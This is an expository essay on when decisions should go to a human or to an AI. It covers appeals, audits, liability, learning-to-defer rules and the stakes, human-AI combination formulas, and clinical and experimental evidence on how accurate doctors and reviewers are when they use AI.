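An explanation is of limited use unless the person affected can appeal to somebody able to act on it. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, a guide to the GDPR, specifies that the reviewer must have the authority and the capability to change the decision. Appeals can preserve most of the AI's advantage in accuracy. Suppose that the AI's 500 errors in the benefits office are all wrongful refusals, and that half of those claimants appeal, along with 250 people whom it rightly refused. A reviewer who gets 80% of the appeals right corrects 200 errors and introduces 50. The office ends up with 350 wrong decisions, compared with 500 without appeals and 800 if officials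 decided every claim.

The arithmetic works because people who have suffered an error are more likely to appeal than others. It fails when they don't know about the error. A woman whose cancer the AI missed receives a letter saying all is well, and has no reason to contest it. People who are ill, frightened or short of money may not appeal even when they know the decision was wrong.

Audits can find errors that nobody complains about. A hospital can compare a sample of the AI's readings with later diagnoses and check whether it misses more cancers in some groups of women than in others. Green favours this kind of institutional oversight. Green's proposal would require an agency to justify an algorithm publicly before using it and to show evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would have a chance to review and reject the plan. An audit does little for the individual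 patient, but it can lead the hospital to correct a fault that would have harmed many later patients.

Institutional liability makes the organisation pay for harm whether or not any employee was at fault. The EU has moved in this direction with a product liability directive that covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

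Liability of this kind also avoids some of the distortions that come from blaming individuals. A hospital that pays the full cost of every error has a financial reason to give the decision to whichever of the human or the AI is wrong less often. The incentive weakens when patients never discover the error, and it fails when the harm exceeds everything the organisation owns. A developer with €1 billion in assets loses no more from a €100 billion disaster than from a €1 billion one. For harms on that scale, regulators would have to control the decision in advance, for example by requiring independent approval before the developer releases a system.

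## The case for dividing decisions case by case

A hospital that has either the radiologist or the AI system read all its mammograms will give some of them to the less accurate reader. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the AI system alone would make 80 errors, but the total would fall to 64 if the radiologist read the scans of women with breast implants and the AI system read the rest.

A deferral rule sends each case to the human or the AI, whichever is likely to do better on it. People who favour such rules agree that relative competence should determine who decides, but they object to judging competence by an average across cases. They also deny that high stakes can settle who should decide.

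### From declining to answer to choosing who answers

The idea began with machines that could decline to answer. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out when they should. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits might be able to reject unclear ones. If the penalty is *c* for a rejection and *L* for a wrong answer, the program should reject any digit that it has more than a *c*/*L* chance of misreading. With a rejection penalty of 50 and an error penalty of 1,000, the limit is 5%. If the error penalty is 100,000, the limit falls to 0.05% and the program rejects many more digits.

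Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, whoever reads the digit next. That works if the next reader is always right, or is wrong equally often on every kind of digit. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives an example where it fails. A model is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment and has learned to mark these cases as uncertain, so under Chow's rule it passes them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

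Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, in which a system uses past cases to learn where it and the doctor each tend to make mistakes. In their experiments, which used partly simulated data and decision-makers, this made the combined decisions more accurate and less biased. For example, if a doctor tends to misjudge patients from one group, a less biased model should decide more of that group's cases itself.

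Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the best rule exactly. If *x* is what the system knows about a case, *Y* the correct answer and *M* the human's answer, the system should defer when

max P(*Y* = *y* | *x*) ≤ P(*M* = *Y* | *x*).

The left side is the chance that the system's best answer is right, and the right side is the chance that the human's is. The human may know things that *x* leaves out, such as what the patient said in the consulting room. The system doesn't need these facts, only the human's accuracy on cases that looked like this one.

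Mozannar and Sontag also show that the AI system that is most accurate on its own isn't always the best partner for a human. Suppose a radiologist reads 600 ordinary scans perfectly but struggles with 400 difficult ones. One AI system is right 90% of the time on both kinds. Another is right 97% of the time on the difficult scans and 60% on the ordinary ones. Working alone, the first system makes 100 errors and the second makes 252. If the radiologist reads the ordinary scans and the AI reads the difficult ones, the first system makes 40 errors and the second makes 12.

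### How stakes enter the rule

Let *a* and *h* now be the AI's and the human's chances of error on one particular case, and *c* the cost of the human's time. By the earlier test of whether an expert is worth paying for, the human should decide when *L*(*a* − *h*) is greater than *c*, or

*a* − *h* > *c*/*L*.

The table shows what a hospital gains by giving three different cases to the human, if review costs 50.

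| AI's chance of error | Human's chance of error | Net gain if an error costs 1,000 | Net gain if an error costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3% | 40 | 8,950 |
| 4% | 3% | −40 | 950 |
| 2% | 6% | −90 | −4,050 |

When the AI's error rate is 4% and the human's is 3%, human review at the lower stakes costs 50 and avoids an expected loss of 10. At the higher stakes it avoids an expected loss of 1,000, so it is well worth the money. Review breaks even when an error costs 5,000. When the AI's error rate is 2% and the human's is 6%, the human should never decide, and raising the stakes makes the human's decision more harmful. As *L* grows, *c*/*L* falls towards zero but never below it, so high stakes can justify paying for a small improvement in accuracy, but not giving the decision to the less accurate judge.

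Deciding by stakes gives the right answer in the 4% and 3% case, which may be why it seems sensible. It goes wrong when people assume that every high-stakes case is like that one.

The rule can account for both arguments for human authority from the previous sections. The AI's expected error rate, *a*, should allow for hidden weaknesses, so doubts about how it performs on unfamiliar cases raise *a*. If having an answerable person decide is worth a fraction *v* of the loss, the condition becomes *a* − *h* > *c*/*L* − *v*. With *v* at 3%, people would keep grave cases even if their error rate were up to almost three percentage points higher than the AI's.

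When one kind of error is worse than the other, the threshold for human review should depend on the AI's answer. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) derives a separate threshold for each answer. Suppose review costs 50, a false alarm 100 and a missed cancer 2,000, and the reviewer never errs. An all-clear from the AI is then worth reviewing if the chance of cancer is above 2.5%, but a warning is worth reviewing only if the chance that it is false is above 50%. If the hospital can't review all these cases, it should choose the ones with the largest expected savings.

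Human review isn't worth its cost when errors cost little. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on online content moderation, sets the cost of a human review at about 64% of the cost of an error. At that cost, even a moderator who never made mistakes would be worth consulting only when the AI was at least 64% likely to be wrong.

A stricter error limit requires more human checks, but it doesn't necessarily make an all-human process the better choice. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026), people check a selection of an AI's answers until the combined evidence meets a set error limit. Tightening the limit from 5% to 0.01% raised the cost of this method from 714 to 2,081 units. The cost of relying on people alone rose from 1,102 to 3,421 units, so the saving from selective checking grew slightly, from 35% to 39%.

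The burden of review also depends on how busy the reviewers are. If sending one scan to a radiologist delays ten other patients, and each delay does 5 units of harm, the review's total burden is 100 units instead of 50. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes such delays in its deferral rule. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gives medical language models a third option, requesting more evidence before deciding or handing over the case. A missing blood test may be easier to get than a specialist's time, though repeated requests can also delay treatment.

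### What the rule requires

A deferral rule depends on accurate estimates of *a* and *h*. Suppose an AI system reports a 2% chance of error on a scan when the real figure is 10%, and the radiologist would be wrong 4% of the time. The rule leaves the scan with the AI. If an error costs 100,000, this choice adds 5,950 to the expected cost, after subtracting the 50 saved on review. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best results when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each type of answer as a partial remedy.

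*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how well eight language models judge when to hand over a decision. Each model predicted an outcome, such as whether a lender had approved a loan or readers had labelled a comment toxic, then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a human. The models were right 75% to 80% of the time on average, but their choices implied an expected accuracy of 76% to 97%. They also accepted different levels of risk. One tended to act once its chance of being right passed about 53%, while several tended to hand over cases even above 90%.

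Newer models have overtaken all eight, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems, but the training result is more instructive. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju taught one model to calculate the expected cost of acting, using a figure they supplied for the accuracy of predictions on that kind of case. The model then made the right choice almost every time, including on a type of task it had not been trained on. Without the figure, it made one up, and its choices were right only about 84% of the time. It is easy to teach a model this calculation, but someone still has to measure the error rates it depends on.

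Human error rates are hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 4% and 3%, a hospital needs about 5,300 cases with known outcomes from each reader, for every type of case it wants to distinguish. Once the rule is in use, the hospital stops learning how radiologists would have done on the scans it gives to the AI. It can keep its estimates up to date by having both radiologists and the AI read a random sample of scans.

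*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) reports the first test of learning to defer on medical images with readings by real radiologists. The data covered 324 chest X-rays and 14 possible findings. The AI system was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists working alone 91.9%, and radiologists who saw the AI's output 92.3%. An ordinary deferral rule, which chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist, was right 92.0% of the time, no better than using the AI for everything.

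Sun and colleagues then gave the rule a third option, a radiologist who could see the AI's output. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with about 38% of cases going to radiologists. A version that used only the type of finding did as well as any other, so the rule gained nothing from using the image itself. This is encouraging because a hospital could write such a rule on one page. But the gain is surprisingly large, given that the added option was right only 92.3% of the time on average. The sample was small, and Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists' readings into those of one composite reader, so the result doesn't establish that the method would work for an individual radiologist.

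### Authority as a reason to pay attention

The deferral rule treats the human's error rate as fixed, but that rate may depend on who has the final say. People may stop practising skills they seldom need, and may also stop trying. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) uses an economic model to show why an organisation might put a human who is less reliable than the AI in charge to keep that person trying.

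A manager and an AI system both look for a good project for a firm. The AI identifies the firm's best project with probability *E*. The manager's probability of success depends on effort. The manager prefers a somewhat different project, which is worth *b* to the manager, while the firm's best project is worth only a fraction *β* of *b*. Whoever has authority chooses the project, but accepts the other's suggestion after finding nothing. If neither finds anything, the firm does nothing.

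If the AI has authority, the manager's effort matters only when the AI fails, so the benefit of trying harder is *b*(1 − *E*). If the manager has authority, effort also benefits the manager when the AI succeeds, because the manager can choose the option they prefer instead of the AI's. The benefit is then *b*(1 − *Eβ*), which is larger whenever the manager and the firm want different things.

Suppose the AI succeeds 50% of the time. With *b* at 0.5, *β* at 0.2 and a simple formula for the cost of effort, the manager succeeds 45% of the time when in charge and 25% otherwise. The firm gains 100 from its own favourite project and 95 from the manager's. Its expected gain is

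- 0.45 × 95 + 0.55 × 0.50 × 100 ≈ 70 if the manager decides, and
- 0.50 × 100 + 0.50 × 0.25 × 95 ≈ 62 if the AI decides.

The firm does better with the manager in charge, although the AI is more reliable and always picks what the firm wants. This is entirely because the manager makes more effort when in charge. If the manager succeeded 45% of the time under either arrangement, the firm would gain about 71 by letting the AI decide. Athey, quoted in Miller (2020), says that putting people in charge of decisions an AI would make better can be worthwhile because it "motivates them to pay attention."

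A better AI can even lead to worse results. In one version of the model, a manager who shares all the firm's goals would always find the best project if there were no AI. Once an AI finds it half the time, the manager puts in half the effort, and together they succeed only 75% of the time. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, or one whose choices the manager dislikes enough to work harder. The second option would be hard to defend in a hospital, where patients would suffer from the AI's bad choices whenever the doctor failed to step in.

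This argument depends on how strongly effort responds to authority, how closely the human's goals match the organisation's, and how reliable the AI is, but not on the stakes. Multiplying both of the firm's gains by 1,000 wouldn't make it any more or less attractive to give the manager authority. In the model, the AI should always decide if it is reliable enough to outweigh any extra effort from the human, which is always the case for a perfect AI.

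Athey and colleagues did not test their model on real workers. In the model, managers work harder to get their own way, whereas a radiologist may try hard because a patient could die. There are other ways to keep people alert, such as the planted test cases described earlier. A deferral rule also gives radiologists full authority over the scans they receive, so they can't count on the AI to decide those.

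### Combining judgements by a fixed rule

Choosing one party to decide each case wastes any useful information the other has. An alternative is to combine both judgements with a formula that gives the doctor's opinion the same weight every time, based on past accuracy. Unlike an override, this doesn't require the doctor to decide when to trust their own opinion over the AI's.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested this on 2,133 written descriptions of patients. Physicians provided 40,762 sets of diagnoses through an online platform, and five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed the five most likely diagnoses for the same patients. Software matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then scored its source's weight divided by its rank on that source's list, so a second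 choice counted half as much as a first choice from the same source.

Suppose two physicians each have a weight of 1 and an AI has a weight of 1.2. One physician ranks pneumonia first, the other asthma, and the AI bronchitis, but all three rank a blood clot in the lung second. A second place earns half the weight, so the clot gets 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.6 points. That is more than any of the first choices gets, so the formula ranks the clot first.

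The five models combined did better than 85% of the physicians, but adding one physician to any of the models made the diagnoses more accurate. Mixed groups of physicians and models outperformed groups of only physicians or only models. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

Zöller and colleagues attribute this to people and models making different mistakes. Depending on the model, the AI's list omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. An individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and a group of five physicians in 55% to 65%. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to give the same wrong answer than two models were. Wrong diagnoses therefore tended to be spread across many diseases, while correct ones received points from several sources.

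These results probably overstate the benefit in ordinary practice. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their teaching value, and individual physicians failed to list the correct diagnosis in 49% of them. About 59% of the physicians were still in training. Two of the researchers co-founded the platform and have a financial interest in it. The models are also several generations old, and the most accurate one gained least from human help. Physicians may add less to current models, especially if those models miss fewer of the diagnoses a physician would catch.

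Zöller and colleagues suggest, as a next step, asking for a second human opinion only when the first physician and the AI disagree, which can save physicians' time. In the earlier set of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the AI and the human disagreed on 240 and were both wrong on 30. If a second physician settled the disagreements and was right 80% of the time, 78 errors would remain, compared with the AI's 100. But disputed cases are likely to be harder than average, and if the second physician was right on fewer than 71% of them, the hospital would make fewer errors by following the AI.

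### Fitting advice to the person who receives it

Where the law or the hospital gives a person the final say, designers can still choose what the AI recommends and when. People don't follow every recommendation, and a recommendation can change how they weigh the risks, so the best one may not be what the AI would do if it were deciding alone.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who suffers more from a mistake if they made it by rejecting the AI's advice. Suppose jailing a harmless defendant does 1 unit of harm and releasing one who reoffends does 4. A judge should then release anyone whose risk of reoffending is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the algorithm recommends jail, and the judge expects 5 more units of harm from being blamed if the defendant is released and reoffends, the limit falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or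 10%. The judge will then jail a defendant with a 15% risk despite believing that release is better for everyone else.

One remedy is for the algorithm to recommend jail less often, to offset the judge's excessive caution. Another is for it to give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. The judge then loses some information but can use what they learned in court without fear of contradicting the algorithm.

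*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) describes a later experiment in which 1,083 people chose which of 25 fictional job applicants to hire. Participants saw the job each applicant wanted, and the algorithm saw only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. Every engineering applicant was good, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Someone making the best use of either the job or the personality type alone would get 76% of decisions right.

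One group received recommendations from an algorithm that would be most accurate if participants always followed it. Another group's algorithm gave the same recommendations, except that it recommended rejecting type E applicants. Most type E applicants were good, but only because the type included engineers, whom participants already knew to hire. Rejection was better advice for the sales and communications applicants, about whom participants were unsure. The second algorithm would have been right only 72% of the time if participants had always followed it.

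| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Most accurate if always followed | 76.2% |
| Aimed at the uncertain applicants | 81.6% |
| Aimed at the uncertain applicants, with some withheld | 80.1% |

People with the less accurate algorithm made the best decisions, and did better than either the human or the algorithm could alone. They often rejected its advice on engineers, and were right to. Withholding some recommendations should have helped a perfectly rational person even more, but it made no significant difference, perhaps because the rule was harder to understand. Of the 961 people who received an algorithm, 376 incorrectly answered at least one question about how it worked, and the benefits were clearer among the rest.

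The task was artificial, and the participants had a chart, which a hospital would not have, showing exactly how job and personality determined who was good. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest starting with decisions that people made without advice, and recommending the opposite choice only for the types of case where reversing those decisions would have helped on average. This assumes that people are at least as likely to accept a recommendation when they would have been wrong as when they would have been right. A hospital can check this by randomly assigning different sets of recommendations to similar cases and comparing the patients' outcomes.

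## Human review and accuracy in medicine and experiments

In the usual arrangement, which is simpler than a deferral rule, the AI gives its answer and then a person decides. People who assign authority by stakes expect the person to catch the AI's worst mistakes. People who assign it by relative competence expect that, when the AI is more accurate, the person will introduce more errors than they correct. This disagreement is factual, so researchers can test it by comparing the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone, and people who see the AI's answer and have the final say.

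### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered experiments that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, described 106 experiments and yielded 370 comparisons, or effect sizes. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

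Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average score of the human with AI − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation of the scores,

with a minor correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If it is 10 points, a *g* of −0.5 means that the human with AI scored 5 points less than the human or the AI alone, whichever did better.

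Across all the experiments, the average effect of combining people with AI, compared with using the stronger of the two alone, was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). With the same spread of 10 points, that is a loss of 2.3 points. Compared with people working alone, the average was +0.64, so people did much better with the AI than without it. An organisation that only compares its staff before and after they get an AI system will see that gain but not the loss. Vaccaro, quoted in MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), warned that many organisations "may be overestimating the effectiveness of their current systems."

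The overall average combines two opposite results. When people alone did better than the AI alone, people with AI did better than either (*g* = +0.46). When the AI alone did better, people with AI did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54), though still much better than people alone (+0.74). Authority by stakes and authority by relative competence conflict only when the AI is better, so the second result is the relevant one, and it favours authority by relative competence.

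In one experiment, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. Seeing the prediction raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but copying it every time would have raised it by 18. Their overrides therefore added a net four mistakes per hundred reviews, so override precision was below one half. For instance, if they rejected the AI's answer on 20 of every hundred reviews, they were right about 8 and wrong about 12.

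The same researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of birds, using an AI that was also right 73% of the time. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. The experiments did not test this explanation directly. If it is correct, people are worst at spotting the AI's mistakes on tasks where the AI outperforms them, and telling them to override it only when they are sure will not help much.

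The effect also depended on the type of task. The average effect of combining people with AI was negative when they chose among a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). Diagnosing a shadow and deciding whether to grant bail are tasks of this kind. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the average was positive (+0.19) but not significantly different from zero. Designers often try to improve human review by showing how confident the AI is or explaining its answer, but neither made a significant difference overall. Only three experiments divided the work between human and AI in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, but it comes from four effect sizes, too few to say whether dividing the work helps.

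These averages are a poor predictor of results at any particular hospital. About 98% of the variation among results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, and the factors Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only some of it. The participants included doctors, students and people doing small paid tasks online. The data also end in mid-2023, before most of the research on doctors using language models.

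Comparing the combination with the better of the two is also slightly unfair to the combination. Suppose a human and an AI are each right 80% of the time in the long run, and a study tests each on its own set of 50 cases. One of them will usually score above 80% by luck, and the higher of the two scores will average about 83%. A human with AI who is also right 80% of the time will then seem to do 3 points worse. This may explain part of the average loss of 0.23, but it probably doesn't explain the hotel review result, where the AI led by 18 points.

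### Whether people can learn when to override

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to find out when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed how the same 74 studies had set up their tasks. Typically, people took part in a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the correct answers.

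In the studies without this feedback, the human and AI together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.17), while in the studies with feedback they did slightly better on average (+0.12). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence that feedback improved results is tentative. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss (−0.31), and explanations with feedback were associated with a gain (+0.30), although the uncertainty range for that gain includes zero. One plausible reason is that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, unless people have seen similar explanations turn out to be wrong.

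No study in the set randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues say that only new experiments can establish the cause. The positive result for explanations with feedback comes from 24 effect sizes, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback.

In three studies with records of individual cases, Berger and colleagues found that participants moved towards a better-performing AI over time if they had informative signals about its performance. Someone who learns to follow the AI every time will match its accuracy, so human review no longer makes decisions less accurate, but there is also no longer any reason for it. To do better than the AI, people have to learn which kinds of case it gets wrong, which takes many more examples because an accurate system makes few mistakes. This is harder still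 for doctors, because a radiologist may wait years to hear about a missed cancer, while participants in these experiments could learn the answer within seconds.

Clinical studies have found broadly similar results. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed data from 52 such studies and found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician working with AI rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, and clinicians gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgement first.

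This last finding is awkward for hospitals that want doctors to record an opinion before seeing the AI's. The procedure is meant to keep the doctor's judgement independent, but doctors who have already written down a diagnosis may be reluctant to give it up, even when the AI is right.

### Trials of doctors using language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which took place in late 2023. Fifty US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, named the most likely one and proposed the next steps. Half could use GPT-4, through the ChatGPT website, as well as their usual reference sources. Graders scored each part without knowing which group the answers came from.

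Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. After statistical adjustment, it scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with only conventional resources. The confidence interval was wide, from 2 to 30 points, because GPT-4 answered each case only three times.

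GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial is mainly of historical interest. It is also weaker evidence than it appears that doctors reject good advice, though people still cite it for this. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts and always gave it the whole case, whereas the doctors asked it whatever they liked. Some doctors may have rejected an excellent answer, but others may never have received one, and an override rule would not help the second group.

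The next trial concerned the choice of treatment and tests, which doctors call management. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 doctors worked on five cases in which new information arrived in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it 35.7%. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, but the confidence interval for the difference between GPT-4 alone and the doctors who used it ranges from the doctors being 9 points worse to 7 points better.

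Doctors with GPT-4 also spent almost two minutes longer on each case. Adjusting for the extra time reduced their advantage over the other doctors only from 6.5 points to 5.4, so slowing down explains little of it. A more serious limitation is that graders gave credit for good suggestions but did not penalize bad ones. In a separate check for harm, graders judged that 7.7% of answers from doctors with GPT-4 could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% from doctors without it. The AI helped doctors think of more worthwhile steps, but the trial gives no sign that it stopped them from proposing dangerous ones.

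The third trial used the same six diagnostic cases and scoring system as the first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) built a version of GPT-4 that worked through each case in a fixed order. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each proposed diagnosis. Of the 70 doctors in the analysis, 27 saw the AI's opinion first and 43 gave their own first.

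Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%. Those who gave their own opinion first averaged 75% before seeing the AI's and 82% after. Everett and colleagues' summary gives 90% for the AI alone, but that is a median, so it isn't directly comparable with the doctors' averages. The AI averaged 87%, 2 to 5 points above the doctors' final scores, compared with a 16-point difference between medians in the first trial.

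| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2023 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, 2023–24 (averages) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, 2024–25, doctor's opinion first (averages) | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Diagnosis, 2024–25, AI's opinion first (averages) | 75% | 85% | 87% |

In the first trial, giving doctors the AI closed 2 points of the 18-point gap between their scores and the AI's. In the third, it closed 7 or 10 points of a 12-point gap. Doctors improved more in the third trial because they used the AI better, not because the AI was better. Its median score was slightly lower than in the first trial (89.5% against 92%), and the doctors' scores without it had hardly changed.

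Everett and colleagues credit the design of their system. Doctors pasted in the case and got a ranked list of diagnoses without having to know what to ask, and the AI pointed out each disagreement. Experience with generative AI may also have contributed. By the team's count, 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial were new to it, compared with 8% in theirs. Because doctors were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, the results cannot separate these explanations.

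The management trial needs a different explanation, because its doctors used ordinary ChatGPT. GPT-4 had a smaller lead over doctors there, so they had less accuracy to lose by overruling it. The questions were also open-ended, so a doctor could add the AI's suggestions to their own instead of choosing between them. This makes the task more like writing a text than choosing one diagnosis, and Vaccaro and colleagues found better results for human–AI combinations on tasks like writing.

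A narrower gap alone doesn't show that the doctor's final say is worth having, since doctors could close the gap completely by always copying the AI's answer. To test whether their judgement adds anything, researchers would have to count how many of the AI's mistakes doctors corrected and how many of its right answers they dropped. The published scores don't separate the two. Everett and colleagues do report that when doctors gave their own opinion first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's opinion. This shows that they took advice well on balance, since changing their minds helped about four times as often as it hurt.

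Doctors occasionally corrected the AI. In one case, the AI said a patient had a fever, but the doctor pointed out that the recorded temperature, 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), was too low, and the AI agreed. The trial's report does not give the number of such corrections. Doctors with AI did not outscore the AI alone in any of the three trials.

People who want doctors to keep grave decisions may reply that averages are the wrong measure, because a reviewer's value lies in preventing the occasional disaster. The third trial has some evidence about very poor answers, but only about the doctors' answers. Having the AI mainly reduced the number of written cases on which doctors scored very badly. It is hard to tell from the 30 answers that Everett and colleagues graded for the AI alone whether doctors would have protected patients from the AI's worst answers.

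### Recent comparisons of AI with doctors

Newer systems have a larger lead over doctors than GPT-4 had in the management trial. In April 2026 Peter Brodeur and colleagues published comparisons in *Science* that included records of real patients at a Boston emergency department. A model from OpenAI's o1 series and two experienced doctors each gave a second opinion from the same records, and other doctors judged the answers without knowing which came from the AI. Using only what staff knew when the patient arrived, the AI named the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for about two thirds of patients, while the two doctors did so for roughly half.

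Microsoft's study, published in the same journal in October 2026, tested whether an AI system could decide what information to ask for. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. Each case begins with a short description, and a separate model reveals other findings from the file only when asked. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, explained this design in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026): "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

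EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors found it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and doctors 47%. A version designed to limit the cost of tests still reached 81% on the difficult cases.

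The doctors in the Microsoft study were generalists working alone. In practice they could refer a baffling case to a specialist or discuss it with colleagues, so the 36% figure understates what a good hospital can do with such cases. The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary work, and the AI still led by 33 percentage points on those.

Neither study tested what happens when a doctor can override the AI, because the AI and the doctors worked separately. The studies support the competence rule's premise that the AI makes fewer mistakes on these tasks, but they don't show whether a doctor with the final say would raise or lower the AI's score. In the Microsoft study, the AI got 83 of every 100 difficult cases right and 17 wrong. A doctor who corrected 5 of the 17 wrong answers (about 29%) would improve the overall result only if they changed fewer than 5 of the 83 right answers (about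 6%) to wrong ones.

Diagnosis also differs from yes-or-no decisions, where overrides must be right more than half the time to improve accuracy. When there are many possible diseases, the doctor and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose a doctor overrides the AI 100 times. The doctor is right in 30 cases, the AI is right in 20, and neither is right in the other 50. Override precision is 30%, but the overrides produce 10 more correct diagnoses than the AI would have alone. A hospital testing its doctors' overrides should therefore compare how many AI mistakes the doctors correct with how many correct AI diagnoses they reject. It should set aside cases where both were wrong, unless one wrong diagnosis leads to more dangerous treatment than the other.

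Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients, rather than simulated cases, will interact with MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments with those that doctors make independently. The study won't provide the missing evidence about overrides unless some of the doctors see the AI's assessment before they decide.

### Why reviewers lose some of the AI's accuracy

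When people with the final say do worse than the AI would do alone, they are combining their own information with the AI's poorly. The most detailed evidence of how this happens comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues had 180 professional radiologists estimate from chest X-rays how likely various conditions were. The experiment varied whether the radiologists could see the AI's predictions and whether they could see the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have.

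Seeing the clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, but seeing the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. The predictions tended to help when the AI was confident and to hurt when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own view, and they treated the two as separate evidence even when both came from the same features of the image.

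A numerical example shows the first mistake. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, or odds of 1 to 9. The AI raises a warning that is nine times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, based on a detail the radiologist has not noticed. The odds should rise to 9 to 9, a probability of 50%. A radiologist who gives the warning half its proper weight will multiply the odds by only 3, the square root of 9, and arrive at 25%. If the hospital orders further tests above a risk of 30%, this patient will not get them.

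The second mistake is the double-counting described earlier. If the radiologist has already noticed the same detail and correctly raised the probability to 50%, the warning should not change it. Counting the warning again at full weight raises the probability to 90%. Counting it at half weight raises it to 75%, which is still too high but closer to correct.

| | Correct probability | Warning at half weight | Warning at full weight |
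|---|---|---|---|
| The AI saw something new | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| The AI saw the same detail | 50% | 75% | 90% |

So training radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the first mistake but make the second one worse. A formula can avoid this dilemma by using past cases to estimate how much the two sources overlap. Zöller and colleagues combined independent human and AI judgements statistically, and Berger and colleagues describe the gains from this approach as well documented.

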